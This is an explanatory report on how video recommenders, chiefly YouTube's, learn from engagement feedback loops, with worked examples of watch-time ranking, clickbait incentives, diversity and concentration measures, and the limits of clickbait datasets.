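# Clickbait and feedback loops in video recommendation: how they work, and whether they make viewing more alike

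## How a video recommender learns from behaviour it helped to cause

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, based on predictions of how they will respond. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) includes the YouTube homepage and the Facebook News Feed among its examples. Video platforms largely predict engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time (the minutes a user spends watching). The platform then trains its next predictions on the engagement that follows its recommendations, creating a feedback loop. One common complaint is that this loop rewards creators for producing clickbait (titles or thumbnails that win clicks by promising more than the video delivers). Another is that it narrows what each person watches or makes different people's viewing more alike, which are separate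 effects that are often confused.

### From billions of videos to one screen

No platform can run a heavy calculation on every video for every visitor, so platforms filter videos in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two stages, in which one model retrieves candidates and another ranks them. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) keeps this outline but adds an earlier moderation stage, in which the platform removes items that break its rules. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a very large short-video platform where several retrieval systems nominate candidates from a pool of billions, a ranking model scores hundreds of them, and a final "packing" stage arranges what appears on the screen, partly for variety and partly for business reasons.

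The score is a single number representing the value of showing this video to this person now, and the platform decides what goes into it. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) balanced several competing objectives in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. For its current models, YouTube tracks "satisfied engagement", which Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tokens are All You Need* as a mix of prolonged watch time and positive actions such as likes and saves. Click-through rate, the share of an item's appearances that lead to a click, is a poor score on its own because it favours deceptive videos that people abandon. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) gives this as the reason for preferring watch time.

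### Once round the loop

Suppose somebody uploads a twelve-minute video about sourdough bread. The retrieval model selects it for people who have watched baking videos, the ranker gives it a high score, and it appears on a few thousand homepages. Those people see a title and a thumbnail, and they decide whether to click based on these, before watching any of the video. The platform logs who saw the video, who clicked and how long they stayed.

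*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, adapted from Google's Gemini language models, that now retrieves candidate videos for YouTube. In the paper's scaling tests, the model's input covered roughly a user's last hundred watches. It is trained to predict videos that users clicked, and each click's chance of entering the training sample depends on a reward that the engineers define. They keep training the model on new engagement, at about 250 million examples a day. If home bakers clicked on a sourdough video and stayed, the model becomes more likely to propose it to people with similar histories. If they scrolled past, the video's score falls and it is shown to fewer people. The model has no responses to learn from for videos that were never shown.

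That gap in the record is large. *PIE* (2023), on Facebook Watch, warns that big recommenders train mainly on data from items they recommended earlier. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that categories a user had not recently encountered made up only 6.2% of what was shown on the short-video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. The ranker overestimated clicks by 14.7% in these unfamiliar categories, compared with 4.2% in familiar ones.

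Surprisingly, the ranker overrated unfamiliar videos. Under the simplest account of feedback loops, a ranker with too little data would underrate them. That account may still hold for videos the ranker scored too low to display, because a platform can compare predicted with actual clicks only for videos it displayed.

Popularity bias is another form of the same problem, in which a recommender tends to favour popular videos because it has more data on them. Li and colleagues trace this bias to the way retrieval models have traditionally learned what a video is, which is from the other videos people watch alongside it. A new or obscure video has little such history, so models that also read the video's content can do better. He and colleagues found that 95% of their new model's impressions were spread over 2.6 times as many different long videos as the old model's, and 13 times as many Shorts.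 The skew in what people see is therefore partly a design choice, but *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that search, browsing and front pages also feed popularity, and that these channels reinforce one another.

A toy model in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) helps show how strong such a loop is. Its viewers have no tastes. They watch a random pick from what the recommender offers, and the recommender offers each type of video with a probability proportional to the number of such videos in the viewer's history. Suppose a viewer has watched ten videos, six of them about football, and the probability equals the share. The next video is then about football with probability 0.6. If it is, football's share rises to 7/11, or 64%; if it isn't, the share drops to 6/11, or 55%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%.

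So on average, this loop preserves football's lead, even one that arose by chance, but doesn't increase it. Steady drift in one direction requires something more, such as a recommender that responds more than proportionately to what the viewer watches, or a viewer whose tastes change with what they see.

### Two suspected effects

Clickbait is suspected of changing which videos get made. Creators can see which titles and thumbnails bring clicks, and they make more of what earns them money. That changes the pool of videos for everyone, including people who never click on clickbait. The platform is also suspected of narrowing what each person watches by showing them more of what they have already watched, which could happen even if nobody uploaded another video. Either effect could occur without the other, since a platform might show each viewer lurid thumbnails on many subjects, or honest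 thumbnails on only a few.

Creators seem to respond to what a recommender rewards. When Su and colleagues reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, more of those videos went on to find an audience than in the comparison group, and the gap kept widening. They attribute the widening to creators in the favoured group producing more such videos. This is evidence about exposure as a reward, but not direct evidence about how creators package their videos.

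### Narrower, more alike, more concentrated

Claims about what people watch need a distinction between exposure, which is what the platform shows a user, and consumption, which is what the user goes on to watch. Three quantities then describe consumption:

- Individual diversity is how varied one user's own consumption is.
- Homogenisation is a rise in how similar different users' consumption is.
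- Concentration is how far total consumption falls on a few items.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each video's share of viewing. If four videos take 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of all viewing, the HHI is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. If each takes 25%, the HHI is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, the lowest possible value for four videos. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally watched videos that would be just as concentrated, which is about two for an HHI of 0.52.

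Now take two viewers who watch the same amount, with cooking and football as the only subjects.

| | Each viewer's own HHI | Overlap between the two | HHI of total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch half cooking, half football | 0.5 | complete | 0.5 |
| One watches only cooking, the other only football | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| Both watch only football | 1 | complete | 1 |

From the top row to the middle row, each viewer comes to watch a narrower range, the two become less alike, and the totals stay the same. The reverse change is homogenisation in which both people watch a wider range than before. From the top row to the bottom row, both viewers come to watch a narrower range and total viewing becomes more concentrated, but the two are as similar as before.

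*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses variance to measure how varied viewing is. Each video has a position on a genre scale. "Intra-user diversity" is the variance of positions within one user's viewing, averaged over users, and "inter-user diversity" is the variance of users' average positions. Suppose cooking is at 0 and football is at 1. If every viewer divides their viewing equally between the two, intra-user diversity is 0.25 and inter-user diversity is 0. If half the viewers watch only cooking and the other half only football, intra-user diversity is 0 and inter-user diversity is 0.25. The total is the same in both cases, but the variety has moved from within viewers to between them. The paper defines the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, which is zero in the first case and grows without limit as viewing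 approaches the second.

How alike two people's viewing appears depends on whether it is compared by subject or by video. Two people who watch only football match exactly by subject, but they may not have watched any of the same videos.

The measures also diverge in less simplified settings. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers using Amazon purchase data and reported that the loop made individual purchases more diverse but concentrated total demand on a few products. The follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), added music listening and varied how often simulated users took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. After two simulated years, heavier reliance on recommendations went with slightly more varied shopping under some algorithms and much more varied listening under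 all of them. But as reliance went from none to total, overlap between shoppers more than doubled under three of the eight algorithms, while overlap between listeners rose by about 15% at most.

Individual diversity fell over the course of each simulation, at every level of reliance on the recommender. The same simulations therefore support both "recommendations broaden people" and "people get narrower", depending on whether you compare heavy with light reliance or later with earlier. Even simulated users who ignored the recommender narrowed, probably because the model draws 40% of their options from their own past favourites, so the algorithm can't explain all of the decline over time. The simulations show that the quantities can diverge, but not how large the gap is on a real platform.

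### What a viewing log leaves open

Suppose someone's viewing log contains nine football videos and one cooking video. The platform may have offered fifty of each, and the person clicked on 18% of the football videos and 2% of the cooking videos. Or it may have offered ninety football videos and ten cooking videos, and the person clicked on 10% of each. The log would be the same whether the person preferred football or was just offered more of it.

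Records of what a platform displayed can show what a viewer had to choose from, but they can't separate the viewer's taste from the recommender's influence, because the platform targets videos to each viewer. Suppose it showed someone ninety football videos and ten cooking videos. It may have offered the football videos because this person had been searching for a football club all month, in which case taste caused the exposure. The cooking videos weren't a fair sample of cooking either, because the ranker picked the ten it predicted this person was most likely to click. Observed viewing mixes taste, exposure and targeting, so a log of what people watched can't by itself show what the algorithm caused. This distortion, known as algorithmic confounding, affects recommenders trained on such logs as well as research that uses them.

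A recommender's effect is the difference between what people watched and what they would have watched without it. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* notes that recommendations account for up to a third of traffic on several very popular sites, but that little is known about how much of that traffic would have arrived anyway, for instance through search. It proposes looking for products whose direct traffic suddenly jumps. If the jump does not come with new demand for the items recommended alongside those products, the recommender caused the extra clicks on those items. The method only covers products that have such a jump.

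An effect of recommendations is always relative to some alternative, such as a chronological feed, a list of the most popular videos, or last year's algorithm. Studies that choose different alternatives can therefore legitimately get different answers. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani list comparison with a baseline algorithm among three common meanings of "amplification", and consider all of them hard to justify or hard to measure consistently.

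Randomly assigning users to groups keeps differences in taste from biasing a test of a new algorithm, because the groups start out alike on average. But creators usually serve all the groups, so if the algorithm changes what creators make, the comparison group gets the new videos too, which hides the effect of that change. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users were recommended videos only from their own 5% of the pool. This matters a great deal for clickbait because the suspected harm is a change in what creators make.

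In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) propose that researchers give up "filter bubble" as a working concept and measure three linked variables: what the platform shows, what users engage with, and what users think. Their examples of filter-bubble measurements each cover a different one of these. One study measured what the platform shows by averaging the political slant of the videos YouTube recommended. Another measured engagement, using the share of people's news-site visits that went to outlets of the opposite slant. A third dealt with what users think. It simulated how opinions spread across the follower networks of real social media platforms and computed how far each user's opinion differed from those of their neighbours. Two studies could therefore find that a platform does badly on slanted recommendations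 and well on actual visits without contradicting each other, if people ignore much of what it recommends.

The algorithm directly controls only how engagement affects what the platform shows next. Researchers can measure this effect with bots, and a bot that watches one kind of video tends to get more of it. But bots stick to one kind of video more rigidly than people do, so the results can overstate what a person would see. How viewing affects thinking, and how thinking affects the next click, depends on a person's psychology and the rest of their life.

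Stray and colleagues also hold that a feedback loop is of interest only if it changes what people think. That seems right for political persuasion but too strict for judging whether viewing becomes more alike. If an audience converges on a handful of videos, other creators lose viewers even if no one's opinions change.

To test the full loop, they sketch three experiments on real users, one for each link. The experiments would use the same measures and take perhaps six months to run. In their example of violent extremism, researchers would first raise a user's apparent engagement with extreme videos and observe the recommendations. Researchers would then alter the recommendations and survey the user's sympathies, and finally track what the user goes on to watch. In 2023, the best studies of recommenders they knew of covered one or two of the links, and the only one that modelled all three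 was a simulation.

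## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and satisfaction

In March 2012 YouTube changed what its recommender rewarded, and total views on the site fell by about a fifth in a day. The company has since said it wanted to reduce clickbait, so this is a real case of a platform changing creators' incentives. It is much less useful for judging whether viewing became narrower or more alike, because YouTube gave figures for total views and total watch time but none for individual diversity, homogenisation or concentration.

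### The 2012 change

When YouTube began building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by overall popularity on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches or from links people shared elsewhere. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who has worked on the recommender for over a decade, gave this account in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog.

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendation in early 2011, and described what followed in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The team valued views above everything else, so it set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views surged, but the engineers found that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and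 get a man in his living room talking about the punch. Each click counted as a success even if the video disappointed the viewer, so a search that took five attempts scored five times as high as one that worked first time.

In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube told creators that it had been choosing suggestions by clicks, and compared this to recommending TV shows by how many people had briefly flipped to them. From the following week, watch time would be the main signal, though clicks would still count. YouTube warned that videos that failed to hold viewers would lose views over time.

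YouTube made the switch on 15 March. Goodrow remembers daily views falling by about 20% and colleagues nearly panicking, until they saw that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

The new ranking almost certainly caused the drop, because little else could remove a fifth of a huge site's views overnight. It is less clear whether people were clicking on less clickbait. Views would fall if people stopped clicking on misleading videos, but also if they watched longer videos and had time for fewer of them. YouTube did not publish the share of clicks that ended within seconds before and after the change, which you would need to tell these explanations apart. Business Insider repeats an AdWeek figure that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, but a lot besides the ranking could have changed in that year.

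In August YouTube published a longer explanation, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company conceded that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, mentioning cleavage thumbnails in passing, and reported that viewing time had risen "immediately" and kept rising. In October YouTube announced that it had started re-ranking search results by watch time as well. It reported "less clicking, more watching" in its experiments, but gave no figures for either claim.

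In the August post, YouTube was open about a commercial motive. Viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, but households were still spending several hours a day on television, and YouTube wanted to grow. More watching would also bring in more revenue. By 2019 a spokeswoman was describing the change as a way to reduce deceptive clickbait, according to Fortune (2019). YouTube may have had both motives. Either is a reason to demote a video that people abandon after ten seconds, but only the commercial motive is a reason to promote one that holds people for a long time without being much good.

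Some creators lost a lot of traffic. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos, could no longer pay his mortgage and would have to go back to work. Goodrow adds that the videos were misleading. Views held up for the most popular creators and for those whose videos people watched to the end.

A hypnotic kitten video by the creator behind the blog Will Video for Food rose to first place in YouTube's results for "cute kitten". The creator's slow-building video about farts, once Google's top result for the word, had sunk over the previous year, and the creator guessed that casual viewers lacked the patience for it. If so, the new ranking hurt videos with slow starts as well as videos with false promises. These are anecdotes, though, and YouTube hasn't released a breakdown of which channels lost views.

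### Two videos, ranked two ways

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a thumbnail of a knockout punch, but the video only shows a man talking about the punch. The other has a dull thumbnail but shows the fight in which it happened.

| | Click-through rate | Average viewing per click | Clicks | Minutes watched | Expected watch time per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking | 10% | 1 minute | 100 | 100 | 6 seconds |
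| Fight footage | 4% | 5 minutes | 40 | 200 | 12 seconds |

The video of the man talking ranks first by clicks, but the footage ranks first by expected watch time per showing, which is the click-through rate multiplied by the average viewing time per click. If YouTube gives the talking video's 1,000 showings to the footage, clicks on those showings fall from 100 to 40 and minutes watched double from 100 to 200, the same pattern as in 2012.

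When clicks are the target, a creator can gain by changing only the title and thumbnail, and loses nothing if the video then disappoints.

Ranking by watch time removes much but not all of this incentive. Suppose the owner of the fight footage puts a lurid thumbnail on it. The click-through rate doubles to 8%, and because some of the new viewers expected something bloodier, average viewing falls from five minutes to three. Expected watch time per showing still rises, from 12 seconds to 14.4. Exaggeration hurts a video's ranking only when the drop in average viewing outweighs the extra clicks.

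It also tempts creators to pad their videos. Suppose the footage lasts six minutes and its owner stretches it to twelve with slow-motion replays and a long introduction. Viewers who click now stay for seven minutes instead of five. They watch a smaller share of the video (58%, down from 83%) and may well enjoy it less, but expected watch time per showing rises to 16.8 seconds.

Long videos collect more watch time than short ones, even when creators don't pad them. Zhao (2024) calls this duration bias and argues that it makes watch time an unreliable measure of interest. Several existing corrections adjust watch time for video length. One of them, the share of the video that people watch, favors short videos instead, because ten-second clips are easy to finish.

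By August 2012, YouTube knew that some creators had shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers watched, while others had lengthened theirs to gain more watch time. The company told them that neither tactic would reliably work. It argued that long videos are harder to sustain, and that it was ranking videos by how much they added to the viewer's whole session, including whatever the viewer watched next.

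The second argument is better. If someone watches a three-minute recipe and then two more videos, a session measure gives the recipe some credit for what followed, so its creator has less reason to stretch it. The first argument applies only to clumsy padding, because a creator still gains whenever padding adds more viewing time than it loses by boring people. A bigger problem is that a session measure can't distinguish an evening somebody enjoyed from one they regret. Goodrow acknowledged this in 2021, writing that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

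### The 2016 ranker

Covington and Adams described a neural network that ranked videos by expected watch time per showing, which is what "optimising for watch time" meant in practice. YouTube has since replaced much of that system.

The network's last step is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, here whether the viewer clicks. It works with odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If YouTube shows a video N times and k of those showings lead to a click, the odds of a click are k / (N − k).

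The engineers changed how much each showing counted in training. A showing without a click counted once. A showing with a click counted in proportion to how long the person watched, so a five-minute view carried five times the weight of a one-minute view. The top of the fraction therefore becomes the total watch time, and the odds that the model learns are

total watch time / (N − k).

Expected watch time per showing, E, is total watch time / N. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by N gives learned odds of E / (1 − p), where p is the click-through rate. When clicks are rare, the odds are close to E. With a p of 2%, they overstate it by about 2%.

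For the video of the man talking in the earlier example, the learned odds are 100/900, or 0.111, against a true value of 0.100 minutes per showing. For the fight footage, they are 200/960, or 0.208, against 0.200. The odds overstate watch time more for the more clickable video, but this would change the order only if the first video's true watch time per showing were already within about 6% of the footage's. To rank videos for a viewer, the system takes the exponential of the model's raw output to get the odds, then sorts by them.

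A single model thus accounts for both the chance of a click and how long the viewer then watches. But it doesn't measure whether the viewer liked the video, so seven minutes of watching count the same whether the viewer loved it or came away annoyed.

### The 2019 ranker

By 2019, YouTube's engineers treated the gap between what people watch and what they value as a central problem. Kumthekar and colleagues described a ranker that chose which videos to suggest next. It made many predictions about each candidate, whereas the 2016 model had made one. Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper* reproduces their paper in full.

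The predictions cover engagement, meaning clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, meaning actions such as liking, dismissing or rating a video. The ranker multiplies the predictions together, giving each one a weight that engineers tune by hand.

Those weights can change which video ranks first. For example, a score could multiply expected minutes per showing by the predicted rating raised to some power, with that power as the weight. The original fight footage has 0.20 expected minutes and a predicted rating of 4.5 out of 5, while the padded version has 0.28 minutes and a predicted rating of 3. The padded version wins with a weight of zero or one half, but with a weight of one, the original wins by 0.90 to 0.84. The same predictions can thus produce a ranker that favors watch time and gives satisfaction little weight, or one that resists padding, and the engineers did not publish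 their weights.

When one network predicts several largely unrelated behaviours, improving one prediction can worsen another. The engineers gave the network several small sub-networks, called experts, with a separately learned mix of them for each prediction. They tested this on live YouTube traffic against a design in which all predictions shared the same layers. With the same amount of computation, the design with four experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.20% and survey satisfaction by 1.22%. A larger version with eight experts raised them by 0.45% and 3.07%. Some of that gain came from size alone, since enlarging the shared-layer design to match produced gains of 0.1% and 1.89%.

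Both measures can therefore rise together, and satisfaction rose by more. However, both designs in this experiment already predicted satisfaction, so the test measures the benefit of a better network. Finding out whether adding satisfaction reduced clickbait would require comparing a ranker with satisfaction in its score to one without, and the paper reports no such comparison.

The other half of the paper deals with the feedback loop. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, partly because the best suggestions are there and partly because of the position itself. A model that learns from those clicks will overrate videos that the previous model put first, and will put them first again. This problem is called position bias, and it is a form of algorithmic confounding.

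The correction lets the model account for a video's position separately from the viewer's interest in it. During training, a small side network takes the position in which each video appeared and the type of device as input, and its output is added to the main network's prediction. If videos in the top slot get extra clicks whatever they are, the side network can account for those clicks, and the main network can estimate how much the viewer wanted the video. When the system ranks videos for viewers, the engineers leave out the position, so a video gets no bonus for where an earlier model put it.

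In live tests, this raised the engagement measure by 0.24%. Feeding the position straight into the main network lowered it by 0.07%, and a third method barely changed it.

The engineers wrote that reducing such biases can break the feedback loop the biases cause. The side network does this only partly, because it adjusts for where a video appeared in the list but can't correct for a video never having appeared. Without random shuffling of positions, it is also hard to check how well the model has separated the effect of a position from the quality of the videos usually shown there. The tests measured engagement, so they don't show whether anyone's viewing became more varied.

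The ranker described in the paper scores each candidate video without comparing it to the others on the list. The engineers noted that scoring videos in pairs or as whole lists could make recommendations more diverse, but they chose the simpler method because it took less computation. Diversity here means variety in what one person is shown. Viewers had apparently noticed a lack of it, as YouTube (2019) acknowledged complaints the same year about getting too many similar recommendations.

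### Asking viewers what they thought

In that 2019 statement, YouTube described its answer to misleading titles as a move from views to satisfaction, which it measured through likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". This simplifies the history, because the 2012 posts are about watch time and don't mention surveys. In April 2019, Fortune reported that YouTube was developing an internal metric called "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. The company used such metrics to decide how it paid staff as well as how it built the recommender.

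In 2021, Goodrow gave the fullest account of the surveys. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and asks for a reason when the rating is low or high. Only videos rated four or five count towards what it calls "valued watchtime". Since most people never answer, YouTube trains a model on the responses it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some responses out of the training data and checks the model's predictions against them.

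That check is sensible, but it tests the model only on people who answered the survey. If people who ignore surveys feel differently about what they watch, the held-back responses won't show it. YouTube has not published the response rate or the accuracy of the predictions.

Viewers can also honestly report being satisfied with videos that make false claims. Goodrow's example is a viewer who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube doesn't want to recommend such videos, so it has human evaluators assess information quality and trains classifiers on their judgements. The classifiers' output can override the engagement and satisfaction signals.

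Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. This is surprising if the recommender was already maximising watch time, because an extra restriction can't improve a system that does so perfectly. A plausible explanation is that these videos increased watch time on the day but put some people off coming back, an effect that a model trained on immediate behaviour would miss. Goodrow did not explain how the company made the comparison, so it's hard to know how reliable the figure is.

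### What YouTube says it aims at now

In its current help pages, YouTube gives the recommender two goals, which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term satisfaction. A one-page guide from YouTube sorts the signals about a video's performance into three groups:

- Appeal is whether people choose to watch, which includes click-through rate.
- Engagement is how long they watch.
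- Satisfaction is whether they enjoy it, judged by likes, dislikes and surveys.

YouTube still uses clicks and watch time to recommend videos, and has added viewer satisfaction. In Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery at YouTube, described the addition as an attempt to learn how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

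The mix also varies between parts of the site. According to YouTube, the homepage relies mainly on a person's watch history, while suggestions for the next video rely mainly on the current one. In 2026, PPC Land reported, Beaupré said that every viewer gets a different ranking. A channel's overall click-through rate therefore averages the results of many separate decisions about whom to show its videos to, and a low rate may just mean that YouTube tried the videos on a less interested audience.

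How much weight YouTube gives satisfaction relative to watch time is disputed. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, says YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being despite its public statements. The question came up in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether YouTube and Meta had built their platforms to be addictive to children. A lawyer for the plaintiff confronted Goodrow with the company's old goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, which would have been more than seven times the 2012 level. Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reported that Goodrow replied that YouTube is "not designed to maximize time" and aims to give people value. Four months earlier, a senior Google executive had told investors that the recommendation systems were driving "robust watch time growth", according to PPC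 Land.

These statements could both be true, because a recommender that satisfied people more might also keep them watching longer. But YouTube says satisfaction guides its rankings without publishing the data needed to check this. Outsiders would need to know how much weight each signal gets, or see an experiment showing which one YouTube follows when satisfaction and watch time conflict. The technical evidence is compatible with either side's account. The 2019 ranker included satisfaction with an undisclosed weight, and the "satisfied engagement" that YouTube now tracks still includes watch time.

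### Shorts, and what a view now means

Clickbait depends less on clicks in Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes. In the Shorts feed, the next video starts without the viewer choosing it from a thumbnail, so the viewer's main decision is whether to stay or swipe. A creator who wants to over-promise there has to do it in the opening seconds.

YouTube has published less about how it ranks Shorts. According to *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates*, a guide from AIR Media-Tech, which sells services to creators, YouTube has confirmed that Shorts and longer videos have separate recommendation systems. In late 2025, analysts noticed that Shorts more than about a month old were losing views and suspected that the feed had begun to favour new uploads, but Search Engine Journal found no confirmation from YouTube.

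YouTube itself announced a later change in October 2026, saying that it would give priority to originality, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026). OutlierKit's *YouTube Algorithm Updates 2026*, another vendor's guide, adds that original Shorts now rank higher and that videos copied from other creators with nothing added reach fewer people. Originality is a property of the video and its source, so YouTube is again overriding the recommendations that viewers' behaviour alone would produce.

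Meanwhile, the public view count has become a weaker measure of what viewers choose to watch. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum viewing time. On 24 August 2026 it extended the rule to every format, so a long video now gets a view as soon as it starts playing, even if it plays only because someone's cursor rested on its thumbnail. YouTube (2026) calls the older measure an "engaged view", which requires a click or watching past the first few seconds. It says that recommendations have not changed and that creators' earnings, click-through rate and average viewing time are still based on engaged views.

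If YouTube's description is right, this change makes little difference to the ranking, but it matters a lot to outside researchers. A view used to be a rough sign that someone had watched a video, but many views now show only that someone was exposed to it. A researcher who compared public view counts from before and after August 2026 could wrongly conclude that viewing had surged, or had shifted towards videos that autoplay often, even if people were watching the same things as before.

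## Sensational thumbnails on YouTube: how common they are, whether they pay, and what the platform does

Ranking by watch time makes a false thumbnail less profitable, but it leaves creators some reason to exaggerate. It is hard to establish how many do so and how much they gain. Researchers have labelled tens of thousands of YouTube videos as clickbait or not, but they mostly sought out clickbait, so their collections can't show how common it is. YouTube runs randomised tests of thumbnails, which could show whether sensational ones increase viewing, but it reports the results to individual creators. These studies and tests cover how creators package videos and how many views or minutes follow, but don't measure individual diversity, homogenisation or concentration.

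### Three things that people call clickbait

Suppose a baker uploads a video in which a loaf collapses in the oven. A thumbnail of the kitchen on fire would be a false promise, since nothing burns. The title "I changed one ingredient and this happened" would withhold information, because viewers would have to click to find out which ingredient. A close-up of the flattened loaf next to the baker's horrified face would be vivid but accurate.

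The burning kitchen is clearly clickbait because it promises more than the video delivers. The coy title is clickbait only if the answer disappoints. The flattened loaf isn't clickbait, and it may help people find a video they will enjoy.

Researchers define clickbait differently. Zannettou, Chatzis and colleagues (2018), in *The good, the bad and the bait*, focused on uploaders who deliberately mislabel videos to gain views and advertising revenue. *Clickbait in YouTube Prevention, Detection and Analysis of the Bait* (2021) also covers exaggerated headlines with phrases such as "You Won't Believe", which often work by withholding information.

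Two datasets from 2026 differ in the same way. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (Naveed, Pervez and colleagues, 2026) looked for misleading thumbnails and did not count minor exaggeration if the thumbnail still represented the video's subject. *YTClickbait21K* (Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, 2026) judged titles as well as thumbnails, and told labellers to consider whether a title held back key information or used sensational language.

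| | Naveed and colleagues | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as clickbait | Thumbnails with false promises, a mismatched theme or more than minor exaggeration | Titles and thumbnails with withheld information, hype or false images |
| Sample | 2,843 videos from searches and recommendations in eight countries | 21,238 videos from 40 chosen channels |
| Labelled clickbait | 1,359 (48%) | 9,653 (45%) |
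| Labelling | Two people, with disagreements dropped | Three people, with the majority deciding |
| Agreement (Cohen's kappa) | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. With these proportions, a kappa of 0.65 means two labellers agreed on about 83% of videos, compared with about 50% by chance. Islam and colleagues' labellers had different ideas of what clickbait is, but they still rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.79 out of 5 on average.

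The other study probably had higher agreement because its question was narrower. People agree more easily on whether a scene appears in a video than on whether a title is too coy. Naveed and colleagues had their labellers watch videos of under five minutes in full and skim the beginning, middle and end of longer ones. Islam and colleagues' labelling screen showed the title, thumbnail, description, channel, views and likes. Labellers could spot hype from this information, but they could not tell whether the video matched its title and thumbnail.

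Naveed and colleagues also found that deceptive titles were rare in their collection. If that holds more widely, most of the deception on YouTube is in thumbnails, and what people dislike about titles is mostly hype and withheld information.

### Why about half of each dataset is clickbait

Nearly half the videos in the table's datasets are clickbait. The share is almost the same in an older dataset from *Clickbait Detection in YouTube Videos* (2021), with 3,919 clickbait videos out of 8,219. These shares may not reflect YouTube as a whole, because researchers assembled the datasets to train or test software that detects clickbait, which is easier with plenty of examples of both clickbait and other videos.

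Naveed and colleagues set out to collect 200 misleading and 200 honest videos from each of the eight countries, so the share of misleading videos was close to half by design. They searched for trending terms, and in Pakistan, searching for a single character such as "f" or a full stop turned up more misleading videos. They also followed YouTube's recommendations, because watching one misleading video tended to bring up others. These methods are sensible for finding misleading thumbnails, but they can't show how often an ordinary viewer sees them.

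Islam and colleagues chose their channels for popularity and variety. Entertainment channels such as MrBeast and BRIGHT SIDE had more attention-grabbing titles, while BBC News and Reuters were largely factual. The 45% would therefore be lower if they had replaced a few entertainment channels with news channels.

Zannettou and colleagues trained a model on a small number of hand-labelled videos and used it to classify a large unlabelled collection, according to a summary from IMDEA Networks, a research institute. This approach could, in principle, cover far more of YouTube. The summary describes the problem as having a "great extent".

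The result of such an exercise depends on the labels. *BaitRadar* (Gamage, Labib and colleagues, 2025) describes a later detector, built from six models covering features such as titles, thumbnails and comments, that was 98% accurate on 1,400 videos. Islam and colleagues point out that it borrowed labels from Zannettou and colleagues that applied to whole channels, not to individual videos. With labels like these, a model can score well by learning what certain channels look like, even if it can't tell an honest video from a misleading one on the same channel.

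To estimate how common misleading thumbnails are, researchers would need a random sample of either uploads or the thumbnails viewers see. Suppose 5% of uploads have misleading thumbnails, and YouTube shows each of those videos three times as often as other videos. Misleading thumbnails then make up about 14% of the thumbnails viewers see. Researchers could correctly report either figure, depending on what they sampled.

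### Why high view counts prove little

The misleading videos that Naveed and colleagues collected had over 7.6 billion views in total, an average of about 5.6 million each. This shows that misleading videos can draw huge audiences, but not that their thumbnails are the reason. The videos were found through trending searches and recommendations, which tend to turn up videos that are already popular, so a misleading video that few people watched had little chance of being included.

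Large channels also have the money to make both eye-catching thumbnails and popular videos. Suppose a large channel and a small one each upload 100 videos. Every video gets a million views on the large channel and 10,000 on the small one, whatever its thumbnail. The large channel uses sensational thumbnails on 80 of its videos and the small channel on 20. Videos with sensational thumbnails then average 802,000 views, nearly four times the 208,000 average for the rest, although the thumbnails made no difference.

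Comparing videos within a channel removes that problem but leaves others. A creator may save the most dramatic thumbnail for the video with the most promising subject. If the recommender then shows that video to more people because they like the subject, the extra views appear to come from the thumbnail.

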